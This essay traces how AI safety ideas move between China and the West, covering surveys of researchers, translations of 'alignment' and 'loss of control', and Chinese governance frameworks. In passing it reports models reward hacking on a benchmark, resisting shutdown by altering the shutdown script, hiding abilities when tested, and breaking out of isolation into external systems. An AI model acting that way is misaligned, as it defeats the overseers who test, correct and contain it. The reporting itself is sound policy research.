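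Suppose one of four answers to a mathematics problem is right and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. An answer's advantage is its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, so the right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Leaving out the separate model that predicts scores saves a lot of memory.

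GRPO spread quickly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Hugging Face added the algorithm to its free training software. The Allen Institute replaced PPO with it in the last stage of training an updated version of its Tülu 3 model. The French company Mistral used a modified form for Magistral, its first reasoning model.

GRPO trains a model on whatever reward the developer chooses, so it is not a safety method, though safety researchers can use it. It also brings familiar problems, such as reward hacking. DeepSeek used it to train R1-Zero, which cheated far more often than V3 in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*.

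### Two common claims

Ideas about AI methods also move from China to the West, as GRPO shows. The same is true of safety research, although the evidence there is narrower. American researchers have built on Safe RLHF and used BeaverTails as a standard test. Most of what else comes from China is models, which Western researchers use to test ideas that began in the West.

The second claim, that Chinese safety work mostly repeats Western work, has some support. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which applied the Shanghai framework, used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. It covered about 20 Chinese and Western models, and the newsletter Import AI described the results as similar to those of Western laboratories. Such repetition is still useful, because if two groups with different funders and governments find the same dangers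 in each other's models, the finding is less likely to reflect one laboratory's interests.

The university web page of Zhou Bowen, who heads Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes the assessment as "adopted by international AI safety institutions". It doesn't name the institutions, so this is weak evidence of influence abroad.

The adaptations also differ in how much they add. Safe RLHF gave researchers a new way to formulate an old problem. The open-weight framework addresses risks that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI avoid with their main models by keeping the weights private. FLAMES applies a Western kind of test to a language and values that earlier tests had covered poorly, and Guide-Align moderately improves on constitutional AI.

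These are well-known examples, not a random sample of the dozens of papers that Chinese teams now publish each month. A fairer test would draw papers at random from both countries and have reviewers who can't see the affiliations judge how much each one adds. Many American safety papers also make small changes to existing methods, so a high share of derivative work in China would mean little without the American share to compare it with.

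## Surveys and interviews of researchers

Conference records don't show which papers researchers chose not to submit, or why. Publication data don't show what researchers read without citing, whom they ask for advice, or whether the two communities worry about the same dangers. Learning these things requires asking researchers directly. The main international surveys of AI researchers group Chinese respondents with the rest of Asia, so the more specific evidence on China comes from interviews and from people who have lived there.

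### The AI Impacts surveys

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

For the 2023 survey, they collected about 21,800 names from 2022 papers at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, IJCAI and AAAI) and in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 92% of these people and offered them $50 to complete a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so that people wouldn't reply just because they were worried about risk.

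They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

The organisers ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, they wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people they had invited by mistake.

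| Round | Replies | Response rate | Year by which machines have a 50% chance of beating people at every task | Respondents who want more AI safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 68% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 70% |
| 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 72% |

The median answer to the general question about extinction rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. Portfolio does not report results by country or the share of respondents in China.

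### Answers from researchers educated in Asia

Grace and colleagues divided the 2023 respondents by where they had studied as undergraduates. Of the 1,609 people in their regional comparison of forecasts, 624 (39%) had studied in Asia, 499 in Europe and 414 in North America. Those who had studied in Asia expected machines to beat people at every task 11 years earlier than everyone else did.

| Median probability, 2023 | Studied in Asia | Studied in North America |
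|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or a similar loss of human power | 10% | 5% |
| Long-run effect of such machines is extremely good | 15% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, for example human extinction | 5% | 5% |

The Asian group was more hopeful about good outcomes, but it also gave a higher probability of extinction when asked specifically about it. The difference in extinction estimates may be smaller than it looks, because people tend to answer in round numbers. A median can therefore jump from 5% to 10% when the share of people answering 10% or more passes one half. In 2023 that share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, so a difference of a few percentage points could produce the whole gap between the medians.

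The Asian result may also not hold for people educated in China. Suppose half of the Asian group studied in China and 40% of that half answered 10% or more, compared with 62% of the other half, who studied in India, South Korea and elsewhere. Then 51% of the whole group would have answered 10% or more, so the Asian median could be 10% even though the median for people educated in China was lower.

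The regional groups also can't be matched to the paper counts, because the groups are based on where people studied and the counts on where they work. Grace and colleagues have published their anonymised data, so anyone could calculate the Chinese figures if the data include country of study.

By contrast, Chan (2026) argues in an opinion article, *China is scared of AI*, that China generally worries less about AI as a threat to human existence. He attributes this partly to a belief among Chinese companies that rapid self-improvement by AI systems is still a long way off. He thinks Chinese policymakers seem to share that belief and worry more about deepfakes of leaders, forbidden political content and social unrest.

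Both accounts could be right, since Chan describes officials and company founders while Grace and colleagues surveyed conference authors. But his explanation doesn't fit the Asian respondents, who expected very capable machines sooner than others did but gave a higher probability of extinction. Chinese researchers must differ either from Chinese officials and company founders or from other Asian researchers.

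Chan also sees signs that Beijing is taking some large-scale dangers more seriously. Xi Jinping mentioned "loss of control" in July 2026, and a senior official at the internet regulator later warned of "extreme loss of control". The 2023 survey answers predate these statements.

### Who doesn't reply

The organisers invited authors from English-language venues, so the surveys miss researchers who publish only in Chinese. They also miss those who publish only at ACL. Many Chinese researchers were still invited, because they write a large share of the papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

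Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had responded to the survey and 589 who hadn't, and found that people in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited. If this applies to the people who had studied in Asia, they made up roughly 46% of those invited rather than 39%. In *FAQ*, a post defending the survey's methods, Grace argues that correcting for this would make the overall results show slightly more concern and earlier forecasts.

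Payment may explain part of the difference. According to the invitation, people in some countries could only direct the $50 to charity, and the payment service refused some respondents altogether. The paper doesn't name the countries, but if China was one of them, many Chinese researchers had less reason to reply.

A change in who responds can also look like a change of opinion. If the share of respondents educated in Asia had risen by ten points between 2023 and 2024, the forecast for when machines will beat people at every task would have moved forward by about one year (a tenth of the 11-year gap). That would explain only a small part of the five years by which the forecast actually moved.

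The surveys' most serious gap for studying the exchange of methods is probably their coverage of company researchers. In 2023, industry's share of respondents was only 61% of its share of non-respondents. The organisers of the 2024 round also think their sample under-represents researchers at frontier companies, which publish less and less at these venues. The surveys are likely to miss people like the engineers who chose constitutional AI for DeepSeek-V3 or DPO for Qwen2.

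Other surveys have had lower response rates. Grace compares hers with a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had 53% more respondents but a response rate of 4%. Portfolio describes what is probably the same survey, in which 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation.

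### Interviews and fieldwork in China

Unlike a survey of forecasts, interviews can show how an opinion spread. For *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), Singer, Elmgren and Guest drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media and Communist Party documents. They found that Chinese concern about catastrophic risk began with a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. It gained political standing after prominent Chinese figures joined international events and statements, such as Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. Most of this would not appear in reference lists, because few of these contacts led to a technical paper.

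Singer and colleagues concluded that the experts behind the institute appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic risk. They thought the government backed it mainly to take part in international discussions. In their introduction, they don't identify the interviewees or explain how they chose them. If many were founders of the institute, the interviews are good evidence of how it came about but weaker evidence of motives, since founders have good reason to present themselves as sincere.

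A ChinaTalk writer who lived in Beijing met many talented people who would have loved to work on AI safety full-time. They had no established route into the field beyond poorly funded doctoral programmes and a handful of jobs, and people expected graduates to find a "real" job eventually. The writer calls AI safety "more of a hobby" in China, whereas in San Francisco, Washington or London it can be a very well-paid career.

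The writer blames the shortage of jobs more on money than on ideology, partly because Chinese law makes independent organisations hard to fund. State-backed laboratories employ safety researchers, but they tend to be more hierarchical and put more weight on credentials. Young Chinese researchers have far fewer places like the small non-profits where young Americans can spend years on an idea that neither the government nor a leading company considers important.

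I expect the lack of jobs outside the state, universities and companies to affect which questions Chinese researchers study more than how many papers they publish. Concordia AI's monthly count of their papers still rose ninefold in under three years.

The ChinaTalk account is first-hand, but the writer didn't draw a sample. Someone interested in AI safety who moves to Beijing will tend to meet other people who care about it, and will hear less from graduates who never considered the field. A survey could test the money explanation better by asking doctoral students to choose between hypothetical jobs. If half would take a safety job at the same salary as a product development job, but almost none would at two-thirds of that salary, money is probably the main obstacle. If few would take it even at equal pay, lack of interest matters more.

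Interviews about why people didn't work together also suffer from selection bias. American scientists have blamed visas and the legacy of the China Initiative, and Chinese scientists have mentioned the career risks of submitting to NeurIPS. These reasons are plausible, but journalists look for people with a story to tell. Someone who never found a suitable partner abroad is unlikely to appear in an article about decoupling, even if that is the most common reason for not collaborating.

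### Translation and self-censorship

The Chinese word 安全 covers both safety and security, so a survey that asks Chinese researchers whether 人工智能安全研究 (AI safety or security research) deserves more priority could overstate their agreement with American researchers. One respondent may think of deceptive models, another of stolen data and a third of politically forbidden answers, and all three could say yes.

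The organisers could avoid the word 安全 and describe the work instead, for example "research on whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested". They could also give half the respondents the word and half the description. In 2023, Grace and colleagues similarly used two versions of their question on safety research, only one of which mentioned biased AI as an example. They also tested questions by asking people to think aloud while answering. Doing the same with Chinese readers would quickly show what they take 安全 to mean.

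Political caution is harder to deal with. The AI Impacts questionnaire includes a question about how concerned people are about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. A researcher in China might distrust a foreign organisation's promise of anonymity and choose a mild answer. On other questions, political pressure could lead respondents to overstate their concern. Now that Xi has spoken about loss of control, saying that it worries you is politically safe in China, and a Chinese respondent may say so without having thought much about it.

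Researchers in the United States also have reason to be cautious. After the China Initiative, a Chinese-born professor may not want to tell an interviewer about regular conversations with researchers at a laboratory in Beijing.

A list experiment gives respondents more protection. Half see four harmless statements, such as "I reviewed papers last year", and report only how many are true. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have avoided a joint project for political reasons". If the averages are 1.8 and 2.1, about 30% of people have avoided a project, but nobody has admitted it individually. But the method needs many respondents. With 150 people in each half and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error is about 23 points either way, so a result of 30% would be compatible with a true figure of roughly 7% to 53%.

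### Asking about methods directly

The AI Impacts surveys cover forecasts, risks and research priorities. They include no questions about whose papers respondents read or which country's alignment methods they use, so they don't measure how much Chinese researchers have adopted from abroad. Questions about a specific recent paper the respondent wrote would work better than general ones, because people remember a project more accurately than their reading habits.

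| Question | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Which earlier methods did this project depend on, including any that the paper doesn't name? | Borrowing that citations miss |
| Where did you first learn about each method: the original paper, a Chinese summary, published code, a colleague or a course? | How much depends on translators and personal contacts |
| Which methods did you try and abandon? | Influence that never appears in a paper |
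| Have you discussed unpublished work with a researcher in the other country in the past year? | Contact without co-authorship |
| Have you dropped or avoided a joint project in the past three years, and what was the main reason? | Whether politics, money or lack of interest matters most |

The organisers could check some of the answers against the paper's references. The share of methods that researchers name but don't cite would be a rough measure of how much citation counts understate borrowing.

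Concordia AI's database would be a good source of Chinese names for a survey. The 11 key groups in *The State of AI Safety in China* would be too narrow a sample, because Concordia AI identified them through senior authors on several papers. Professors often know less than their students about which code a project used, so the organisers should write to both the first and the last author. They would have to build the American list using Concordia AI's rules.

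The main difficulty in comparing the two countries by survey is that the Chinese field is small. If, for example, 40% of Chinese researchers and 55% of American ones would give a particular answer, the organisers would need about 170 responses from each country to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the 2023 survey's 15% response rate, they would have to write to more than 1,100 people in each. Concordia AI's latest monthly figure of 57 papers implies about 680 a year, with at most 1,370 first and last authors, and probably far fewer because the same professors appear repeatedly. The organisers would therefore have to contact nearly everyone in the Chinese field.

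A Chinese university or professional society could probably get more replies to a survey than a foreign group could. But respondents might then give the answers they think the institution wants, especially about foreign influence. To test for this, a list of researchers could be split in half at random, and two organisations, one in each country, could send the same questions to one half each. If the answers differed a lot, that would suggest people were adjusting them to suit whoever was asking.

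## Translators, institutes and meetings that carry alignment ideas into Chinese

Many Chinese AI researchers read English papers as they come out. Officials, journalists, students and managers are more likely to learn of the same ideas through intermediaries, the people or organisations that select, translate or explain one community's research for the other. Dated documents can show when an idea appeared in Chinese and who used it, but rarely how many people it reached, because publishers, conference organisers and party newspapers seldom release audience figures.

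### Five steps from English into Chinese

On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind RLHF, posted on X that the risk of losing control of superintelligence had become urgent. The Financial Times reported the post, and Lianhe Zaobao, a Chinese-language newspaper in Singapore, relayed that report in *专家：若不加强安全保障 先进AI可能带来致命后果* (2026). The article shows how an idea gets into Chinese, and the traceable record usually ends with an article like this one.

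1. **Selection.** Journalists in London and editors in Singapore each decided that this post was news. Most English writing on AI safety never gets this far.
2. **Translation.** The newspaper summarised the post and quoted a few sentences of it in Chinese.
3. **Choice of term.** For the danger it used 失控 (*shikong*), "loss of control". The word stands in brackets inside Christiano's own sentence, "if this (loss of control) happens", which suggests that an editor supplied it. For alignment the newspaper avoided the technical term 对齐 (*duiqi*) and wrote that AI must "stay consistent" with human interests.
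4. **Audience.** The readers were the general public, mainly outside mainland China.
5. **Reuse.** An official or engineer takes up the idea in a document of their own. Nothing shows that anyone did so with this article.

Five days later China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a framework that uses 失控 prominently. The committee couldn't have researched and written such a long bilingual document in five days, so the dates and the shared word don't establish a link.

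### "Alignment" as 对齐

对齐 ordinarily means lining things up, such as text against a margin, and Chinese office workers also use it for getting colleagues to agree on a plan. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* came out in Chinese in 2023 as 《人机对齐》 ("human-machine alignment"), and by then AI researchers were using 对齐 too.

Official writers have since used the word in different senses. In a 2025 report on AI safety governance, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the government research institute that also tests models, lists 价值对齐失效 among the unknown risks of fast-improving models. ChinAI, a newsletter that publishes Chinese writing on AI in English, translates this as "value alignment lapses".

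TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) uses two more compounds. 安全对齐 ("safety alignment") appears in a passage on models that fail to absorb safety rules during training, which is close to what an American researcher would mean by the term. 价值观对齐 ("values alignment") appears in a passage on training data, where the concern is that false or biased material will make a model's answers less accurate or lead it to produce illegal information. 价值观 is also the word for "values" in the official phrase "core socialist values". A Chinese reader could therefore see alignment treated in one document as a problem of both machine behaviour and acceptable content.

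### "Loss of control" as 失控

失控 is an older and more common word than 对齐, and people use it to describe skidding cars and unruly crowds. In 2010 it was the Chinese title of Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control*, a largely enthusiastic book about systems that nobody directs. In the 2010s, officials used a related phrase, 安全可控 ("secure and controllable"), for information technology that didn't leave China dependent on foreign suppliers.

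The main documents come in this order.

| Date | Who | What they wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A group led by Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister | Principles under which AI should be safe (or secure) and controllable |
| 2021 | An advisory committee to the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua University | Ethical norms that call for AI to stay under human control |
| October 2023 | Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Oxford | A warning about "uncontrolled frontier AI development" |
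| March 2024 | Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing | Red lines that include self-replication and power-seeking |
| July 2024 | The Communist Party's Third Plenum | A call for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI |
| September 2024 | TC260 | Framework 1.0, which covers loss of control |
| January 2025 | TC260 | A draft list of future standards, some on loss of control |
| 2025 | TC260 | Framework 2.0, with a new principle on preventing loss of control |
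| May 2026 | The internet regulator, economic planner and industry ministry | A policy on AI agents that names "operational loss of control" as a risk |
| 14 September 2026 | TC260 | Framework 3.0 |

TC260's official standing matters for the last step, reuse. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee wrote version 3.0 of the framework under the guidance of the internet regulator, with two specialist bodies, research institutes and companies. The framework is guidance, not law, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), expects regulators to use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. The government has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

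Loss of control was one risk among many in the 2024 version and became part of a governing principle in version 2.0 in 2025. In China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" in the logic of governance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that version 2.0 also added the misuse of open-source models and discussed job losses more fully.

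In version 3.0, TC260 describes the danger as present rather than future. It cites models that refused to shut down and altered the shutdown script, models that hid their abilities once they detected a test, and models that broke out of isolation and entered real external systems to improve their scores. The last example closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. TC260 credits only "industry reports" and names no company, so a citation count would show no foreign influence in the passage.

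The word 失控 has also spread to different problems. TC260 uses it for the behaviour of agents in its principle on control, and for a single malfunctioning robot within a group in a section on robots. For AI that escapes human control altogether, it writes 脱离人类控制, "breaking away from human control". A search for 失控 would therefore return passages about faulty warehouse robots and could miss part of the discussion of superintelligence.

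### Books and technology media

Three of the best-known English books on the subject exist in Chinese.

| Book | English edition | Chinese edition | Chinese title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | 2014 | 2015 | 《超级智能》, "Superintelligence" |
| Stuart Russell, *Human Compatible* | 2019 | 2020 | 《AI新生》, roughly "AI Reborn" |
| Brian Christian, *The Alignment Problem* | 2020 | 2023 | 《人机对齐》, "Human-Machine Alignment" |

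The American subtitle of Russell's *Human Compatible* includes "the problem of control", while the Chinese subtitle is about cracking the code of coexistence between people and machines. Publishers change titles to sell books, so this is weak evidence that anyone wanted to play down the danger.

Bostrom's argument that a superintelligent system might escape control was on sale in Chinese by 2015, before any of the Chinese documents in the table were published. Sales figures don't appear to be public. Researchers who read English didn't need the translations, so the translations probably mainly influenced students, journalists and officials.

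Chinese technology outlets such as Synced (机器之心) and QbitAI (量子位) routinely summarise foreign papers and company announcements soon after they appear. An engineer may learn of a method from a summary but cite only the original paper, so the reference list doesn't show the outlet's role.

Errors sometimes reveal secondhand reading. CAICT's 2025 report describes a game of Chinese chess in which DeepSeek's model fooled ChatGPT into accepting invented rules. According to ChinAI, the game was probably ordinary chess, since a well-known chess channel covered the match on YouTube. The mistake suggests that someone along the way relied on a garbled account.

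### The Beijing Academy of AI's conference and other forums

The Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a government-backed research institute, holds a conference each June that brings foreign AI researchers together with Chinese scientists and company heads. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Geoffrey Hinton addressed it by video in 2023.

Singer and colleagues report that several Chinese panellists at the 2024 meeting responded warmly when the US-based physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute. Until then there had been no immediate sign that China might create one.

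At the same conference, the heads of four Chinese start-ups talked about safety, according to Concordia AI. Baichuan's chief executive compared artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause extinction. Moonshot's spoke of a model "possessing its own intentions", while ModelBest's was more worried about robots and end users. These remarks show that the executives knew the arguments, but not that their companies changed how they trained their models.

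Concordia AI also counted the sessions on safety and governance at three conferences with central government support.

| Conference | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| World AI Conference, Shanghai | 10 of 133 forums | 15 of 107 forums |
| World Internet Conference | 0 of 1 AI forum | 2 of 4 AI forums |
| Zhongguancun Forum, Beijing | 0 of 6 AI forums | 0 of 7 AI forums |

The share in Shanghai rose from 7.5% to 14%. The other two conferences had too few AI forums for a percentage to mean much. A count of sessions also doesn't measure attendance, and a forum on "governance" may have had little to do with alignment.

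### Concordia AI

Concordia AI, based in Beijing and Singapore, hosts forums, translates material and runs courses for people in China, though it doesn't seem to have published how many take part. It also publishes reports and a newsletter in English for readers abroad.

Concordia AI's staff also help write the documents that pass between the two communities. Kwan Yee Ng was on the writing team of the first International AI Safety Report, and the organisation wrote risk frameworks with Shanghai AI Laboratory and Z.ai. Its forum at the World AI Conference in July 2026 included the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio, the American sociologist Alondra Nelson, Xue Lan, and Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to Concordia AI, the topics included open weights and self-improving AI.

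Zhou, who also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, is a good example of how ideas can travel with a person. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising each other's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. His vice-chairs come from CAICT, the public security ministry's research arm and two state cybersecurity bodies. Zhou discussed self-improving AI with Bengio in July, and as chair he was in a position to influence Chinese standards in September. But Xinhua's account of who prepared Framework 3.0 doesn't mention him, so his part in it is unknown.

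Much of the evidence on this exchange comes from Concordia AI, including the paper counts, the session counts and many of the English summaries. Concordia AI wants the two countries to cooperate on safety, which may affect what it notices. Its review of 2024 says that it concentrated on experts who had voiced concern about frontier risks, and acknowledges that others disagree. The review is therefore good evidence that such experts exist, but not of how common they are.

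### What party members and officials read

In July 2024, the Third Plenum called for AI oversight, which gave officials a reason to read about the subject. The official English translation used "safety", while translations of some earlier documents had used "security". According to Concordia AI, the party then told members in a study guide not to sacrifice safety for development.

None of this made clear which dangers the party meant. Singer and colleagues note that the official explanation of the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A provincial official writing in *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, went further, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and the control of general-purpose models.

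The clearest case of foreign ideas reaching party officials is an article by Zeng Yi, published on 30 September 2026 in *Study Times*, a newspaper of the Central Party School. Zeng runs a safety institute under the Beijing city government. Colville describes the article as a summary of the 灾难性风险, "catastrophic risks", that international researchers have discussed since at least 2016. Zeng compared a possible AI disaster to Chernobyl and cited the trouble OpenAI and Anthropic have had controlling their agents. He argued that nobody should deploy superintelligence until scientists have confirmed that people can control it, and that people must stay involved when AI systems improve themselves.

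Colville expects many of these ideas to be new to cadres. But *Study Times* publishes many articles, and no one has measured how many officials read this one or acted on it.

Officials also take other lessons from the same foreign events. In September 2026, according to Outlook India, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Chen was warning about AI controlled by a rival, rather than the uncontrolled AI that Zeng describes.

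According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the risk unlikely in the near term. Anyone tracing the idea only by the phrase "loss of control" would count the think tank's report as a success for the idea and miss the disagreement about timing.

### Dialogues and jointly written texts

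The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring senior Chinese and Western scientists together to agree on short statements. Turing Award winner Andrew Yao of Tsinghua is one of the main conveners. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five red lines: AI systems should not copy themselves without approval, seek power, help develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or deceive people. In Venice that September, participants asked governments to coordinate their oversight and fund safety research.

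Six months after the Beijing meeting, TC260 published its first framework. Outlook India describes Chinese framework language about AI that acquires resources, replicates itself and seeks power. Self-replication and power-seeking also appear in the red lines. The overlap may reflect the dialogues' influence on the drafters, but the drafters could also have read about both dangers in English writing on AI safety, where they were already standard.

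Other meetings have dealt with terminology. The Brookings Institution in Washington and a Tsinghua centre compiled parallel glossaries of AI terms, according to Concordia AI. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so a glossary can stop negotiators from confusing the two.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists research problems that its participants, including people from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, thought worth solving together. Both it and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) have a section on assessing the risk of losing control, and the 2026 text adds a list of priorities arranged by policy area. Research problems are easier to agree on than obligations, so the agreement shows common interests but little about what either government will do.

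Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence. According to Singer and colleagues, Zeng Yi sat on the expert advisory panel for the 2025 edition and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua was a senior adviser. Ng is again among the contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Within weeks of its release, a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai posted a summary, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026), which describes the work of more than 100 experts from over 30 countries. The summary shows that researchers in Shanghai read the report promptly, but because it is in English, it does not show that the report reached people who read only Chinese.

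A more recent paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* by Shih, Song and colleagues (24 November 2026), discusses methods each country could use to check that the other was keeping a promise on AI safety. The group of 12 includes scholars from both China and the West. The paper covers checks based on oversight, technical proof and computing infrastructure, and treats all of them as needing further research.

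### The Chinese association

The China AI Safety and Development Association launched at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, as China's counterpart to the safety institutes of Britain and the United States. Singer and colleagues found that it brings together existing bodies, including Tsinghua, BAAI and CAICT, and could not identify any staff, research teams or budget of its own. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. The association's website was only in English, and its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua.

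It is therefore mainly a point of contact for foreigners, and it may also raise its members' standing at home. In July 2025 it hosted a plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

The meaning of the association's documents can shift between languages. In its name, "safety" comes before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues reprint two versions of the proposal it presented in Paris, which have similar differences.

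| Passage | English version | Chinese version, translated literally |
|---|---|---|
| What countries want to cooperate on | AI safety and governance | AI development and safety governance |
| Systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks | Set early warning thresholds for them | Give early warning of them |
| Proposed research network | International AI security research networks | International cooperation network for AI 安全 technology research |

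The second difference is the important one because someone has to define a threshold and test for it, while the Chinese sentence requires only a warning. The difference could be a deliberate softening for domestic readers or the work of a translator who knew the English jargon, and the text alone can't show which.

Contact with foreigners has also included public disagreement. At the time of the launch, Fu Ying disputed Bengio's warnings about releasing powerful open-source models, writing in a Hong Kong newspaper that open-source models make problems easier to find. In 2026, TC260 criticised both open and closed models. It said that outsiders can't audit the safeguards on closed models and that users can remove the safeguards on open ones.

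### From Chinese into English

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has run the ChinAI newsletter since before ChatGPT was released. Subscribers vote on which Chinese text he translates next. They chose the CAICT report over an article on people who resist AI, and later chose the institute's new safety assessments. Payment is voluntary, and everyone gets the same issues. When a report is too long for him to translate alone, Ding asks for volunteers.

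The voting probably gives English readers a selective picture. Subscribers to a newsletter on Chinese AI policy like policy papers, so they see more of what official institutes publish than of ordinary Chinese arguments about AI.

Ding noted that the CAICT report cites a paper on jailbreaks by researchers based in Germany, an international list of software vulnerabilities and Stanford's AI Index. He also found that CAICT's own safety benchmark had narrowed. In April 2024 it covered power-seeking and hostility to humanity, but the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. Tracking only an institute's first use of a foreign idea would miss cases where the institute later drops it.

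Concordia AI's English newsletter is more specialised. A copy of a page from April 2025 shows "over 1,000 subscribers" (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025)). That figure is now old, and some readers may be officials or researchers with more influence than their number suggests. The newsletter has since become more frequent, with four numbered issues in the seven weeks to 29 October 2026, compared with nine in the previous 17 months.

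### What narrows the channel

Two Chinese laws from 2016 limit who can pay for this work. Under the Overseas NGO Law, a foreign non-profit must register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public security authorities oversee the system. An American foundation therefore could not fund a Chinese alignment course by sending money directly to a group of volunteers in Beijing. The Charity Law clarified the legal status of domestic charities but put their work under the party's leadership.

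Many Chinese non-profits then went from getting 80–90% of their money from abroad to getting 80–90% from Chinese sources within a few years, according to research by Shawn Shieh of the British charity ODI, cited by ChinaTalk. The research covers non-profits in general, since hardly any worked on AI safety in 2016.

Chinese donors have not filled the gap. Charities in China received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total, and most of the money went to health and education. The ChinaTalk writer estimates that Western philanthropists spend $250–600 million a year on AI safety, and says independent work in China has "basically no money". Even a large error in the Western estimate would leave a wide difference.

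A professor can translate a paper for students at no extra cost, while a textbook, a yearly course or a full-time translator needs steady funding, which is scarce. State bodies can pay for these, but they choose material that suits their duties.

BAAI is on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to it. The listing may make American institutions cautious about joint projects or sending speakers, though it doesn't prohibit conversation.

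Political limits are harder to measure. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the party's goals constrain what individual Chinese scientists and companies can do, and that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. China has also not adopted some Western proposals. For example, Anthropic has proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not, and relies on standards, security assessments and outside testing.

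### Imported ideas or home-grown concern

The evidence that China imports AI safety ideas comes from specific borrowings. Zeng's article relays foreign arguments, CAICT cites foreign papers, and TC260 uses examples that match incidents at American companies. Seventeen Chinese companies signed their pledge in December 2024, seven months after companies made international commitments in Seoul. Singer and colleagues treat the Chinese association as an example of ideas spreading between political systems without a treaty.

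Chinese concern about AI safety also has domestic sources. The 2021 ethical norms came two years before the Bletchley summit, and the state's interest in "controllable" technology is older. Singer and colleagues found that some Chinese scientists were worried by the late 2010s. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* attributes the government's growing concern largely to advances in the technology, and partly to Chinese groups that kept raising the subject.

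The early dates don't rule out foreign influence, because Bostrom's book had been available in Chinese since 2015 and scientists could read it in English before that. An official who already feared technology that the state couldn't control might also adopt a foreign example to support that view, so the later borrowings don't prove that the concern came from abroad.

Tracing documents can establish the order of events and sometimes the route an idea took. It works best with details that two people are unlikely to invent separately, such as an unusual phrase, a particular experiment or a copied mistake. It is much less useful for general ideas, because people can reach them independently. Anyone who watched agents break out of a test environment in 2026, for example, could have concluded in English or Chinese that people might lose control of AI. Tracing also can't establish what Chinese officials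 would have written if the dialogues and translations had never happened.

On the available evidence, much of the technical vocabulary and many of the examples came from abroad, while the wish to keep technology under control has strong roots in Chinese politics. It is least clear whether foreign contact made officials take loss of control more seriously or mainly gave them words for it. Outlook India quotes Brian Tse, Concordia AI's founder, as saying that experts in the two countries largely agree on the risks and differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised", which fits either explanation.

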